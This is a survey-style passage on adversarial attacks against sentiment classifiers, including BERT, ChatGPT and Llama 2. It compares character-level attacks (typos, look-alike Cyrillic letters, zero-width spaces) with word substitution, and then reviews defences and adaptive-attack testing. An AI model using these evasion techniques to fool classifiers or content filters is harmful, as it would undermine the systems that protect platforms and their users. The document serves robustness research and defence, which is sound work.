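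The "unknown" entry can shift a classifier's prediction towards one class. In a collection of emails, Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown words were in spam, so a typo could make an innocent email look more like spam. Similarly, if unknown words are more common in negative reviews, a typo will push a review towards "negative".

BERT and most later language models split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces that are in their vocabulary. The next table shows what happens to "terrible" in "The acting is terrible". The splits are invented, because each model splits words differently.

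| Change | Text | Whole-word model receives | Word-piece model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | terrible | terrible | terrible |
| Typo | terirble | unknown | ter + ir + ble |
| Look-alike character | terrib1e | unknown | terri + b + 1 + e |
| Synonym | dreadful | dreadful | dreadful |

The synonym is a familiar word to both models. Replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" changes the label only if the model has learned to treat the two words differently, but a typo can change it even if the model treats them alike.

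Some networks process text letter by letter, and a typo can mislead them too. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) shows which words are closest to a misspelled word in such a network's internal representation. For "loral", a misspelling of "local", the closest words included "moral" and "coral".

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that classifiers that read word pieces or letters were easier to fool with misspellings than those that read whole words, even though part of the misspelled word survives. They tried swapping, dropping, inserting and mistyping letters in film-review sentences until the predicted label changed. They did not alter the first and last letters of a word, or any word with fewer than four letters.

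| The classifier reads | Accuracy without attack | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Whole words and letters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Letters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |

Attacks with one edit succeeded 49% of the time against BERT and 26% of the time against the whole-word model. BERT also differs from the other three models in design, but the letter model and the whole-word model share the same basic network, and their rates were 54% and 26%.

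Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. "Beautiful" has eight gaps between its letters, so there are up to 208 ways to insert one letter. A whole-word model treats nearly all of the results as the same "unknown" word, so the attacker effectively has one attempt, whereas a word-piece model can receive a different sequence each time. The results for single types of edit also fit this explanation. Insertions reduced BERT's accuracy to 46.2%, while swaps, of which "beautiful" allows only six, reduced it to 64.1%.

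### Four ways to choose the letters

HotFlip needs the classifier's parameters because it uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible letter change would increase the classifier's error. To combine several changes, it keeps a few of the best partly altered texts at each step. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorts news by topic, and it fooled the classifier on 98% of texts.

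DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues, needs only the classifier's scores. One of its methods for ranking words compares the score for the text up to and including a word with the score for the text before it. Another compares the score for the text from the word to the end with the score for the text after it. The attack then makes a random typo in each of the top-ranked words. With up to 30 edits per review, it reduced an LSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 95.5% to 36.2%. Typos in randomly chosen words reduced accuracy only to 93.9%.

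*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) selects both which word to change and how to change it. It first finds the sentences that matter most, then ranks the words in them. For each word, it tries inserting a space, dropping a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike character or one from a neighbouring key, and replacing the whole word with one that has a similar word vector. It keeps the change that lowers the classifier's confidence most. In one film review, it put look-alike characters into "unfortunately" and "terrible" and a space into "weak", which changed the rating from Amazon's sentiment service from 100% negative to 89% positive.

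TextBugger is therefore partly a word substitution attack, but word replacement was among its least frequent edits against the online services, perhaps because it could choose from four kinds of letter edit and only five replacement words.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, the newest of the four attacks. Charmer puts a test character, usually a space, at every position in the text to find the 20 most sensitive positions. It then tries every character in its alphabet at those positions, keeps the best result and repeats the process, making up to ten edits on short texts. Unlike the attack by Pruthi and colleagues, it can change first and last letters, short words and spaces.

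### What readers notice and what they understand

People who prefer word attacks point out that a good synonym doesn't look like a change, while a typo does. Li and colleagues found some support for this when they asked 297 people to label film reviews and online comments and mark anything suspicious. The participants found about 30% of the attack program's changes. They noticed inserted spaces most often, followed by look-alike characters, mainly a zero in place of an "o". They rarely noticed a "1" in place of an "l", and word replacements were the hardest to spot.

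But a reader can notice a misspelling and still understand the text. "Terirble" has only one plausible reading, so the reader recovers "terrible". If an attack replaces "powerful" with "pompous", the reader can't tell that the review originally contained praise. Visible typos are also less suspicious than they may seem, because real reviews contain many of them. In the texts Li and colleagues used, the original writers' mistakes made up about a third of all errors.

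Tests with readers suggest that letter changes rarely alter the sentiment:

| Study | Texts | Readers chose the original label, unaltered | Readers chose the original label, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | Film-review sentences | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Li and colleagues | Film reviews and online comments | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | News reports | 87.5% | 85.7% |

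In the ratings by Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, word attacks raised the share of wrong labels by about 17 percentage points. The studies used different texts and questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it's large enough that letter changes probably preserve sentiment better.

This advantage disappears if the attack makes too many changes. In one of DeepWordBug's altered emails, "system to the" became "ststem tp hte", and most of the other words had typos too. Editing short words is also risky because a small change can produce a different word. Changing one letter turns "dull" into "full", and adding one space turns "a notable film" into "a not able film". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore reject any edit that produces a word in the vocabulary. This rule is sensible for any character-level test, and an attack that edits spaces should also apply it to both halves of a split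 word.

Some character-level changes are invisible to readers and don't alter the meaning. An attacker can replace a Latin "e" with the Cyrillic "е", which looks the same in most fonts but is stored as a different character, or insert a zero-width space. These changes are close to ideal for fooling the classifier while still convincing the reader, provided that the text isn't cleaned up first.

### What cleaning up the text can undo

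Character normalisation replaces unusual characters with ordinary ones before the text reaches the classifier. A table that maps the Cyrillic "е" to the Latin "e" and deletes zero-width spaces restores the original exactly. Normalisation is harder for "terrib1e", because the digit 1 is correct in "1 star". Converting everything to lower case also undoes changes such as "no" to "No", which was part of TextBugger's attack on one review. Normalisation does not undo a word substitution such as "dreadful", which contains no unusual characters.

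Spelling correction covers more kinds of edit, but it works better on some than on others. Gao and colleagues tested a free program that corrected text before it reached a news-topic classifier, whose original accuracy was 88.5%.

| DeepWordBug's change to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | With spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
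| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

The program can recognise a word with an extra letter quite easily, but a missing letter often leaves several possibilities.

Li and colleagues sent TextBugger's altered film reviews through Microsoft's spelling service. Success rates dropped sharply, but at least a fifth of the attacks still worked.

| Sentiment classifier | Before spelling correction | After |
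|---|---|---|
| Google | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| IBM | 97.1% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 32.2% |
| Amazon | 100% | 20.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 85.4% | 21.1% |

The spelling service repaired fewer than 10% of the word replacements because they are correctly spelled words, like "wicked", which TextBlob's correction also missed. Li and colleagues expect attackers to respond by using more word replacements.

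Pruthi and colleagues built a stronger corrector, a small network that predicts the intended word from the surrounding sentence and the word's first letter, last letter and unordered inner letters. If it can't, it substitutes a neutral word such as "a". The corrector raised BERT's accuracy under one-edit attacks from 45.8% to 75.0%, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary spelling checker. It undid swaps completely, because it ignores the order of the inner letters. However, accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 90.3% to 88.3%.

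The most accurate corrector was not the best defence. A version that consulted a second network for difficult words made fewer mistakes (6.9% of words instead of 10.6%), but BERT's accuracy under attack was lower, at 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = number of different inputs that reach the classifier / number of misspellings tried

If 100 misspellings of a word produce 15 different inputs, the corrector's sensitivity is 15%, and the attacker has 15 chances to fool the classifier. Replacing every doubtful word with the neutral word "a" loses some information, but it also gives the attacker fewer options. The version that does this had a sensitivity of about 11%, compared with 15% for the version with the second network.

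Abad Rocamora and colleagues dispute that correction solves the problem. They used Charmer to attack BERT when it was protected by either the corrector from Pruthi and colleagues or a defence that groups similar spellings and shows the classifier only the group. Both defences assume an attacker who follows five rules: never change the first letter, the last letter or a short word, never change the same word twice, and use only lower-case English letters. The table gives Charmer's success rates when it follows all five rules and when it may break one.

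| Rules | Word corrector | Grouped spellings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| May change short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| May change last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| May change first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| May use any character | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Even under all five rules, Charmer did better against the corrector than the original tests suggest, partly because it could make up to ten edits instead of one or two. The biggest weakness, though, was the assumption about lower-case letters. Character normalisation would remove some of the edits that break this assumption before they reached the corrector, but not those that use ordinary punctuation, capitals or spaces.

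Training on misspelled texts is another possible defense, but the results seem to conflict. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, separates methods that change a particular model's training objective from those that train a general model on altered texts. After Li and colleagues added 2,000 altered texts to the training data, a CNN misclassified only 15.7% of film reviews altered by TextBugger, down from 90.5%. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, BERT's accuracy under attack rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%.

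The likely reason is that Li and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained network on texts altered to fool the old one, while Pruthi and colleagues created new attacks against the retrained model, as a real attacker would. Training on Charmer's edits did reduce the success rate of new one-edit attacks, from 64.0% to 20.3%.

### Both attacks on the same classifier

*Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification* (Tsai, Yang and Chen, 2019) compares misspellings with word replacement on 500 IMDb reviews that a CNN had classified correctly. Misspellings changed 6% of the labels, while two word-replacement attacks changed 65% and 72%.

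The misspellings were at a disadvantage in this test. The program swapped letters in a random half of all words longer than three letters, while the word attacks used the network's parameters to find the most harmful replacements. Random edits of any kind do little damage. When Li and colleagues changed a random 10% of the words in IMDb reviews, they fooled a CNN 1.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for TextBugger. The length rule also protected important short words such as "bad". One review that Tsai and colleagues print contains it four times, and the misspelled version leaves all four unchanged. Their result shows that a CNN tolerates ordinary typing errors, but it doesn't show that character-level attacks are weak.

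Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, made a fairer comparison. They asked 2023 versions of ChatGPT to label texts positive, negative or neutral, and limited every attack to one word. The first two columns of figures give the success rates they report. The last two give the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, which puts all the rates on the same basis.

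| Change | Amazon, reported | SST, reported | Amazon, recalculated | SST, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 36.4% | 52.0% | 35.4% | 52.0% |
| Look-alike characters | 24.0% | 12.9% | 26.9% | 8.0% |
| Typo | 12.7% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 24.0% |
| Word that sounds the same | 5.0% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 8.0% |

For the SST film-review sentences, the reported 52% for synonyms fits only if the calculation leaves out sentences that ChatGPT had already got wrong, whereas the 19.4% for typos includes them. After recalculation on the same basis, synonyms still succeed about twice as often as typos.

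The SST figures are much less certain than the reported sample size suggests. Ouyang and colleagues report using 983 Amazon reviews and 1,101 SST sentences, but no whole number of correct labels out of 1,101 gives their 61.29% accuracy after typos. All the SST figures fit a sample of 31 or a multiple of it. With 31 sentences, synonyms would have changed 13 of 25 correct labels and typos would have changed 6.

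ChatGPT gave different answers to the same input on two devices, so some labels may have changed by chance, which is another reason for caution. Some of the synonyms were also poor. In one successful attack, "a fabric of complex ideas" became "a cloth of complex ideas", which changed the label from positive to neutral. The label may have changed because the new phrase is odd, not because ChatGPT misclassified the opinion.

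Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, also found word attacks more effective than typos. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet, which are all small by current standards despite the paper's title. On Rotten Tomatoes sentences, BERT-Attack changed 80–100% of the labels and typos changed 50–90%. BERT-Attack altered two or three words per sentence and the typo attack fewer than two. All the rates are multiples of 10, so each model may have been tested on only ten sentences, in which case the difference between 90% and 100% is one sentence.

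The comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues is larger, with up to 1,000 texts per test set, and covers more attacks. The table below shows attack success rates on SST-2. The last column is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced in successful attacks on BERT.

| Attack | Changes | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words | 66.4% | 63.2% | 60.1% | 10.1 |
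| BERT-Attack | Words | 69.6% | 64.2% | 57.9% | 12.2 |
| TextFooler | Words | 95.2% | 95.0% | 85.8% | 17.2 |
| TextBugger | Mostly letters | 68.5% | 61.1% | 41.9% | 6.0 |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 81.4% | 84.3% | 50.8% | 3.7 |
| Charmer | Letters | 100% | 99.5% | 95.5% | 1.5 |

Against BERT, the word attacks have success rates of 66% to 95% and the character-level attacks 69% to 100%, so the search method matters more than whether an attack changes words or characters. Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, resisted DeepWordBug's random typos much better than BERT did, but it was nearly as vulnerable as BERT to a faster version of Charmer, which chooses its edits carefully.

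Changing the experimental settings can reverse which kind of attack succeeds more often. Against BERT, Vitorino and colleagues measured success rates of 100% for BERT-Attack and 50% for the typo method by Pruthi and colleagues. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the same two attacks and measured 69.6% for BERT-Attack and 90.9% for typos. The two studies used different reviews and BERT models, and perhaps different limits on the number of edits, so neither result shows which kind of attack is stronger in general.

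All these rates count every changed label, even when the edit also changed the text's sentiment. Excluding those cases would probably lower TextFooler's rate most, because much of its success depends on loose replacements. Charmer changes an average of 1.5 characters, which gives it fewer chances to alter the sentiment, although it can still turn "dull" into "full".

The models in these comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current language models would perform.

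### Resources and queries

A character-level attack needs an alphabet and perhaps a list of real words to avoid, while a word attack needs a replacement dictionary and usually a part-of-speech checker and a similarity model. This makes character-level attacks attractive for languages such as Bangla, where good dictionaries and models are scarce.

The number of queries depends more on the search method. DeepWordBug uses roughly one query per word, because it ranks the words and then makes typos without testing alternatives. In tests by Vitorino and colleagues, the typo attack needed 339–381 queries per successful text, while BERT-Attack needed 85–135. A typo attack that tests its edits one by one can easily use more queries than a word attack, because a word has far more misspellings than synonyms.

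Charmer needs many queries to reach its high success rate. An SST-2 sentence has about 214 positions to test, at one query each. With an alphabet of 60 characters, trying every character or a deletion at 20 positions takes another 20 × 61 = 1,220 queries. One edit therefore takes about 1,430 queries, and an average attack about 2,100. TextFooler needed 166 on similar sentences. Charmer's faster version tries only the single best position, which reduces the total to about 275 queries per edit. The number of queries hardly matters on a tester's own computer, as the full version took 1.3 seconds per sentence against BERT, but it might rule the attack out against a paid service that watches for repeated texts.

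### Choosing a test, or combining them

Character-level attacks are the stronger test for a classifier that receives raw text from the public, especially if it splits words into pieces and nothing corrects the spelling first. They also suit short reviews with a single opinion word, where a loose synonym would change the sentiment. Letter edits seldom change the sentiment, so the tester needs to discard fewer results.

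Word attacks are the better choice if the system already normalises characters and corrects spelling. They are also more realistic for edited text. A company that wants its annual report to score well can choose milder words, but misspelling "loss" would look careless. Only a word attack tests whether the classifier has learned that "terrible" and "dreadful" mean the same.

A classifier's resistance to character-level attacks is weak evidence that it will resist word substitution, and the reverse is also true. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT in three ways and attacked each version with Charmer, a character-level attack, limited to one edit, and with TextFooler, a word substitution attack. TextGrad is another word attack, which uses gradients.

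| Training | Accuracy without attack | Charmer's success rate | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With Charmer's texts | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With TextGrad's texts | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on letter edits didn't protect the model against TextFooler, and training on word replacements didn't protect it against Charmer. Charmer's success rate rose slightly, from 64.0% to 67.3%, but this is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it doesn't show that training on word replacements makes a model more vulnerable to letter edits.

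Running both attacks on the same texts shows how many are vulnerable to at least one. Suppose the word attack changes the labels of 40 out of 100 correctly classified reviews, the character-level attack changes 50, and 25 reviews are in both groups. Then 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 reviews are vulnerable. An attack that mixes both kinds of edit in one text, as TextBugger does, may also change some of the other 35, for example by combining a typo with a synonym when neither is enough alone.

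The tester should apply the system's own normalisation and spelling correction to every candidate text during the search. Correcting the altered texts only after the search makes the system look safer than it is, because the search was not selecting for edits that survive correction.

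## Defending a sentiment classifier against word substitution

Adding "wicked" to TextBlob's lexicon fixes the problem only for that word, and spelling correction does little against a correctly spelled synonym. Defences for trained classifiers are therefore meant to handle many synonyms at once. They can change the text before classification, change the training, or prove that no replacement from a given list changes the label.

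### One code for all synonyms

If a program turns "wonderful" and "wondrous" into the same word before classification, swapping them achieves nothing. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, build a table for this purpose:

1. Sort the vocabulary by frequency, with the most common words first.
2. Take the next word without a code and find up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 among counter-fitted word vectors.
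3. If any neighbour already has a code, copy the code of the closest one. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
4. Give the same code to every neighbour that still lacks one.

If "terrible" is the most common word in its group, the encoding may replace both "awful" and "dreadful" with it. The classifier then trains on the encoded reviews as usual. Wang and colleagues tested the method against the PWWS attack on IMDb, using 200 correctly classified reviews per model.

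| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | With encoding | Accuracy under attack | With encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.7% | 86.8% | 4.4% | 71.1% |
| LSTM | 87.3% | 86.8% | 2.2% | 77.3% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |

The defence lowers accuracy on unattacked text by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The original test was easier because the attack took its replacements from the same counter-fitted vectors as the defence. When Bouri and colleagues attacked an encoded CNN with replacements from WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet in turn, it kept only 62% to 64% accuracy. The result for counter-fitted vectors was also lower than in the original test, so the source of the replacements can't explain the whole difference.

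### Random variants and a vote

A program can also replace words at random and classify several versions of the text. Suppose an attack has produced "The acting is wondrous and the plot is gripping", which the classifier labels negative. Here are five invented variants and their labels.

| Variant | Label |
|---|---|
| The acting is marvellous and the plot is gripping | positive |
| The acting is wondrous and the story is gripping | negative |
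| The performance is wonderful and the plot is gripping | positive |
| The acting is wondrous and the plot is riveting | negative |
| The acting is superb and the story is exciting | positive |

The vote is three to two, so the final label is positive. If each variant had an independent 70% chance of getting the right label, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. If that chance were 40%, the majority would be right only 32% of the time, so voting would lower accuracy. Variants of one review also share most of their words, so the classifier makes many of the same errors on them, which reduces the benefit of voting.

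Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, use random synonyms without a vote. Their program replaces some of a review's words each time the network trains on it, and once before the network classifies it. On 1,000 IMDb reviews, this raised an LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 88.8% to 87.0%. The undefended LSTM's 26.3% is far above the 2.2% that Wang and colleagues measured, so the attack may have been weaker in this test.

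*Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents LRSM, which usually replaces about a third of a review's content words with random words from the training reviews, which need not be synonyms. It makes nine variants of the review this way and averages the classifier's predictions for them. A second model, WVVM, combines LRSM with two older defences, using a small classifier trained on both attacked and unaltered reviews.

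The study took 4,000 reviews each from IMDb and Yelp, half for tuning and half for testing. It used PWWS, TextFooler and BAE to attack an LSTM, a CNN and BERT. Restored accuracy is the share of attacked reviews that get the right label once the defence is in place. The table gives averages over all the combinations.

| Defence | Restored accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGWS: replace rare words with more common synonyms | 70.32% |
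| RS&V: random synonyms and a vote | 75.66% |
| LRSM: random words and averaging | 83.7% |
| WVVM: all three combined | 93.17% |

Randomly changing words in a review probably helps because an attack stops as soon as the classifier's label changes. The altered review is then barely across the decision boundary, so removing a few of the attacker's words can restore the original label. But random changes can flip the label of an unaltered, only mildly positive review just as easily.

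The reported averages suggest that this happens often. WVVM's best version found 93.17% of the attacked reviews, and its combined score implies a precision of about 80%, so about one in five of the reviews it flagged was unaltered. In a test with 1,000 attacked and 1,000 unaltered reviews, it would have found 932 of the attacked reviews and wrongly flagged about 230 of the unaltered ones. On a website where attacks are rare, the wrongly flagged reviews would far outnumber the repaired labels.

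### Undoing known swaps

Enhos and colleagues use the scored list of word swaps from their attack in reverse. If the attack replaces "brilliant" with "brainy", the defence changes "brainy" back to "brilliant". This may produce several repaired versions of a text. The defence then takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels for these versions and the submitted text. In a tie, it uses the label opposite to the original prediction.

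The defence usually leaves unaltered negative reviews alone, because such swaps seldom work in both directions. The defended BERT correctly classified 91.9% of unaltered IMDb reviews, compared with 90.2% for FGWS. The defence's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.4 against TextFooler and 88.4 against PWWS. It had an advantage against TextFooler because a modified version of that attack produced the defence's list.

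The defence reverted 22.1% of the attackers' replacements, and 78.7% of those reversions restored the exact original word, or about 17% of all replaced words. FGWS detected 68.9% of the replacements and restored 42.0% of those exactly, or about 29% overall. The newer defence recovered fewer original words but more labels, presumably because it concentrates on the swaps that matter most.

The list has to be prepared on the same classifier it will defend. A CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 90.46% with its own list but only 62.34% with a list prepared on BERT. A company that replaces its classifier would need to prepare a new list.

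### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their original labels to the training data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *LexicalAT*, train a second network, the generator, to write them. For each word, the generator either leaves it alone or takes one of four kinds of replacement from WordNet: a synonym, a more general word, a more specific word, or a "neighbour" that belongs to the same category, such as "wolf" for "fox". Its reward is

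r = log P(correct label for the original) − log P(correct label for the altered text)

If a swap lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The classifier then trains on both the original and the altered text, and the generator searches for new weaknesses. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on SST-2.

| Test sentences | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, LexicalAT | CNN, ordinary | CNN, LexicalAT |
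|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.61% | 81.60% | 80.62% | 81.58% |
| Altered by the LSTM's generator | 69.91% | 76.44% | 65.62% | 73.70% |
| Altered by the CNN's generator | 68.81% | 74.62% | 68.04% | 76.28% |

LexicalAT roughly halved the damage from word substitution without lowering ordinary accuracy, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of network. This is a mild test, though, because both generators use WordNet and choose swaps without searching through the classifier's answers for each sentence.

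The gains from training with one dictionary may not carry over to attacks that use another. If training repeatedly replaces "disappointing" with words from WordNet, the network learns to give those words a similar effect. A HowNet attack may use a replacement that never appeared in training, so the network's response to it was never corrected. The altered sentences can also mislead the network when a substitution changes their meaning. One of the generator's examples replaces "disappointments" with "boredom", which is a different complaint.

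Even when the defender and attacker use the same dictionary, it allows too many combinations of substitutions to train on them all. Wang and colleagues used PWWS to generate adversarial texts equal to 10% of the training set and retrained their classifiers on them. Under a new PWWS attack on IMDb, the LSTM's accuracy rose only from 2.2% to 3.6%, and BERT's from 40.7% to 52.2%.

Some methods alter the word vectors during training instead of choosing replacement words, so they don't depend on one dictionary. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) compared defences on news reports and IMDb. *FreeLB++*, a method of this type, beat the others by a large margin against TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack.

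### Proofs for a list of synonyms

A certificate is a proof that no combination of the listed replacements changes the label of a particular text. Jia and colleagues obtain it by calculating interval bounds, which are lower and upper limits on the value each number in the network could take, so they don't have to test every version of the text.

Suppose a simple classifier represents each word by two numbers, a and b, and labels a text "positive" if the sum of a − b over all its words is above 0. The text is "charming film", and each word has two listed replacements.

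| Word | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| delightful | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| enchanting | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.2 | -0.1 |
| movie | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| picture | 0.1 | 0.3 | -0.2 |

The first word contributes between 0.4 and 0.7, and the second between -0.2 and 0. The total therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.7, which proves that all nine versions are positive.

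A real network mixes the numbers in several layers, so the method starts with separate ranges for a and b. For the first word, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.4, which allows a contribution as low as 0.1. The second word can still contribute -0.2, so the lower bound is now -0.1 and the certificate fails, although every real version scores at least 0.2. The bound allows for an imaginary word with the a of "delightful" and the b of "enchanting", so a failed certificate doesn't show that an attack exists.

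A certificate covers only the listed words. If "winsome" is missing from the list and contributes -0.1, "winsome film" scores -0.2 and the label changes, even though the proof was correct. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, note that attackers can use other synonyms.

Ordinary networks produce wide intervals, so Jia and colleagues train theirs to keep them narrow. The training minimises

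(1 − κ) × ordinary error + κ × upper bound on the worst-case error

and increases κ gradually. Their models reached 75% accuracy under attack on IMDb, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training on additional altered texts. The price is high, though. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, interval training lowered a CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.7% to 78.6%. They left BERT out of that comparison because current techniques could not give tight enough bounds for such a large model.

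*SAFER* randomly replaces words with synonyms to create variants of a text, then uses the majority label among them, which requires no calculations inside the network. Suppose 75% of a text's variants get the label "positive". If replacing one word leaves 90% of the possible variants the same, the positive share can fall by at most 10 percentage points, to 65%, so the majority stays positive. The program estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical, with a chosen error rate such as 1%.

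The growth-bound method that Bouri and colleagues published in June 2026, S-GBT, limits how strongly a network's output responds to changes in the word vectors. Let δⱼ be the change in the j-th input number, Mⱼ the greatest possible slope of the output in that direction, and Tⱼₖ the greatest possible rate at which the slopes change. Then

|change in output| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

With one input, M = 0.5, T = 0.4 and δ = 0.6, the bound is 0.30 + 0.072 = 0.372. Training penalizes large M and T, which makes the network respond more smoothly.

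The second term can't tighten this bound, although Bouri and colleagues describe the result as a tighter guarantee. M is already the steepest slope in the permitted range, so the first term alone is enough to prove that the output changes by no more than 0.30. Any benefit from T has to come from its effect on training.

Their headline figure of 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" is the share of 1,000 correctly classified texts that survived one search, not the share proven robust. It matches the CNN's accuracy under the SememePSO attack on Yahoo! Answers, where the task is to identify a question's topic. For IMDb, the corresponding figures are 92.3% for the CNN and 92.4% for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

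The next table converts these figures to accuracy under attack and compares them with those for GBM, the 2025 method by Bouri and Saoud that limits only the slopes. The comparison assumes that both sets of figures use the same definition.

| Classifier | Method | Accuracy without attack | Correct texts that survived SememePSO | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
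| CNN | S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM | GBM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 75.5% |
| BiLSTM | S-GBT | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |

S-GBT improves the BiLSTM, but with the CNN it loses more accuracy on ordinary reviews than it gains under attack. These are good results for small networks against a strong search, but they don't show how many reviews have a certificate.

### Real differences that a defence can erase

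All these methods make a classifier respond less to changes in wording, but some of those changes also change the opinion. The problem is clearest in synonym encoding, where step 3 copies codes from neighbour to neighbour. "Great" may be close to "good", "good" to "decent", and "decent" to "passable", so all four words can end up with the same code even if "great" and "passable" are far apart. The classifier would then treat "The food was great" and "The food was passable" as the same review.

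Random replacement blurs the same distinctions, and so does adversarial training when an altered text keeps a label that no longer fits. A certificate can even guarantee a mistake if the list contains a false synonym, such as "mediocre" for "terrible", because the proof requires the classifier to give the same label with either word. The 2025 study of LRSM describes the change from "enjoyable and inspiring" to "tolerable and acceptable" as negligible to a human reader, although the second phrase is much weaker praise.

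Wang and colleagues tested whether lost distinctions between words matter by replacing a random 10% of the words in news reports with arbitrary words. A normally trained CNN lost only 2.4% accuracy. This result may not apply to sentiment, because a short review may contain only one word of praise, while a report about football contains many words that reveal its topic. The test also used a classifier without the encoder, so it didn't measure what the encoder erases.

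Accuracy on unaltered reviews is a necessary check, but IMDb has no lukewarm reviews, so a classifier can do well on it without distinguishing "great" from "passable". A tester should therefore also write pairs of texts in which the opinion really changes, have readers label both, and calculate

sensitivity = pairs with both labels right / all pairs

The review pairs used to measure sensitivity should include reversals, such as "charming" changed to "pretentious", and mixed reviews in which a weaker word changes the overall sentiment. For a classifier that predicts star ratings, they should also include changes that affect only the strength of an opinion. A program that labels every review "positive" is immune to every attack, but its sensitivity to reversals is zero. If a defence raises accuracy under attack from 10% to 70% but lowers sensitivity from 85% to 55%, part of its robustness comes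 from ignoring meaningful differences in what reviewers wrote.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many of the results above come from texts that an attack had altered to fool an undefended classifier. Enhos and colleagues tested their defence this way, as did the study of LRSM. As with training on misspelled texts, a new attack on the defended classifier is a harder test.

A defense can seem much stronger when it is tested on texts prepared against the old classifier than when it is attacked directly. On news reports, Wang and colleagues' retrained CNN classified 86.5% correctly when PWWS had prepared the texts against the old CNN, but only 52.0% when PWWS attacked the retrained CNN itself. With synonym encoding, accuracy fell much less, from 87.0% to 80.5%.

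An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an evaluation that doesn't attempt one fundamentally flawed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers hidden instructions in text that a language model reads, finds that many academic evaluations still use fixed attacks instead of adaptive ones.

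For word substitution, the attack should change with the defence:

- **Synonym encoding:** Give the attacker the code table. Swaps within a group have no effect, so the search should try only words from other groups that readers would still accept.
- **Random variants:** Rate each candidate by its average score over many random draws. A single draw is too noisy to show whether a swap helped. Then submit the final text repeatedly and report how often it succeeds.
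- **Reversed swaps:** Remove every swap on the defender's list from the replacement dictionary and search again.
- **Adversarial training:** Attack the retrained classifier from the beginning, with the training dictionary and with a different one. A classifier trained on WordNet swaps should also face HowNet.
- **Certificates:** First attack certified texts with listed words. Any success reveals an error in the proof or the program. Then allow unlisted synonyms to measure what the certificate leaves out.

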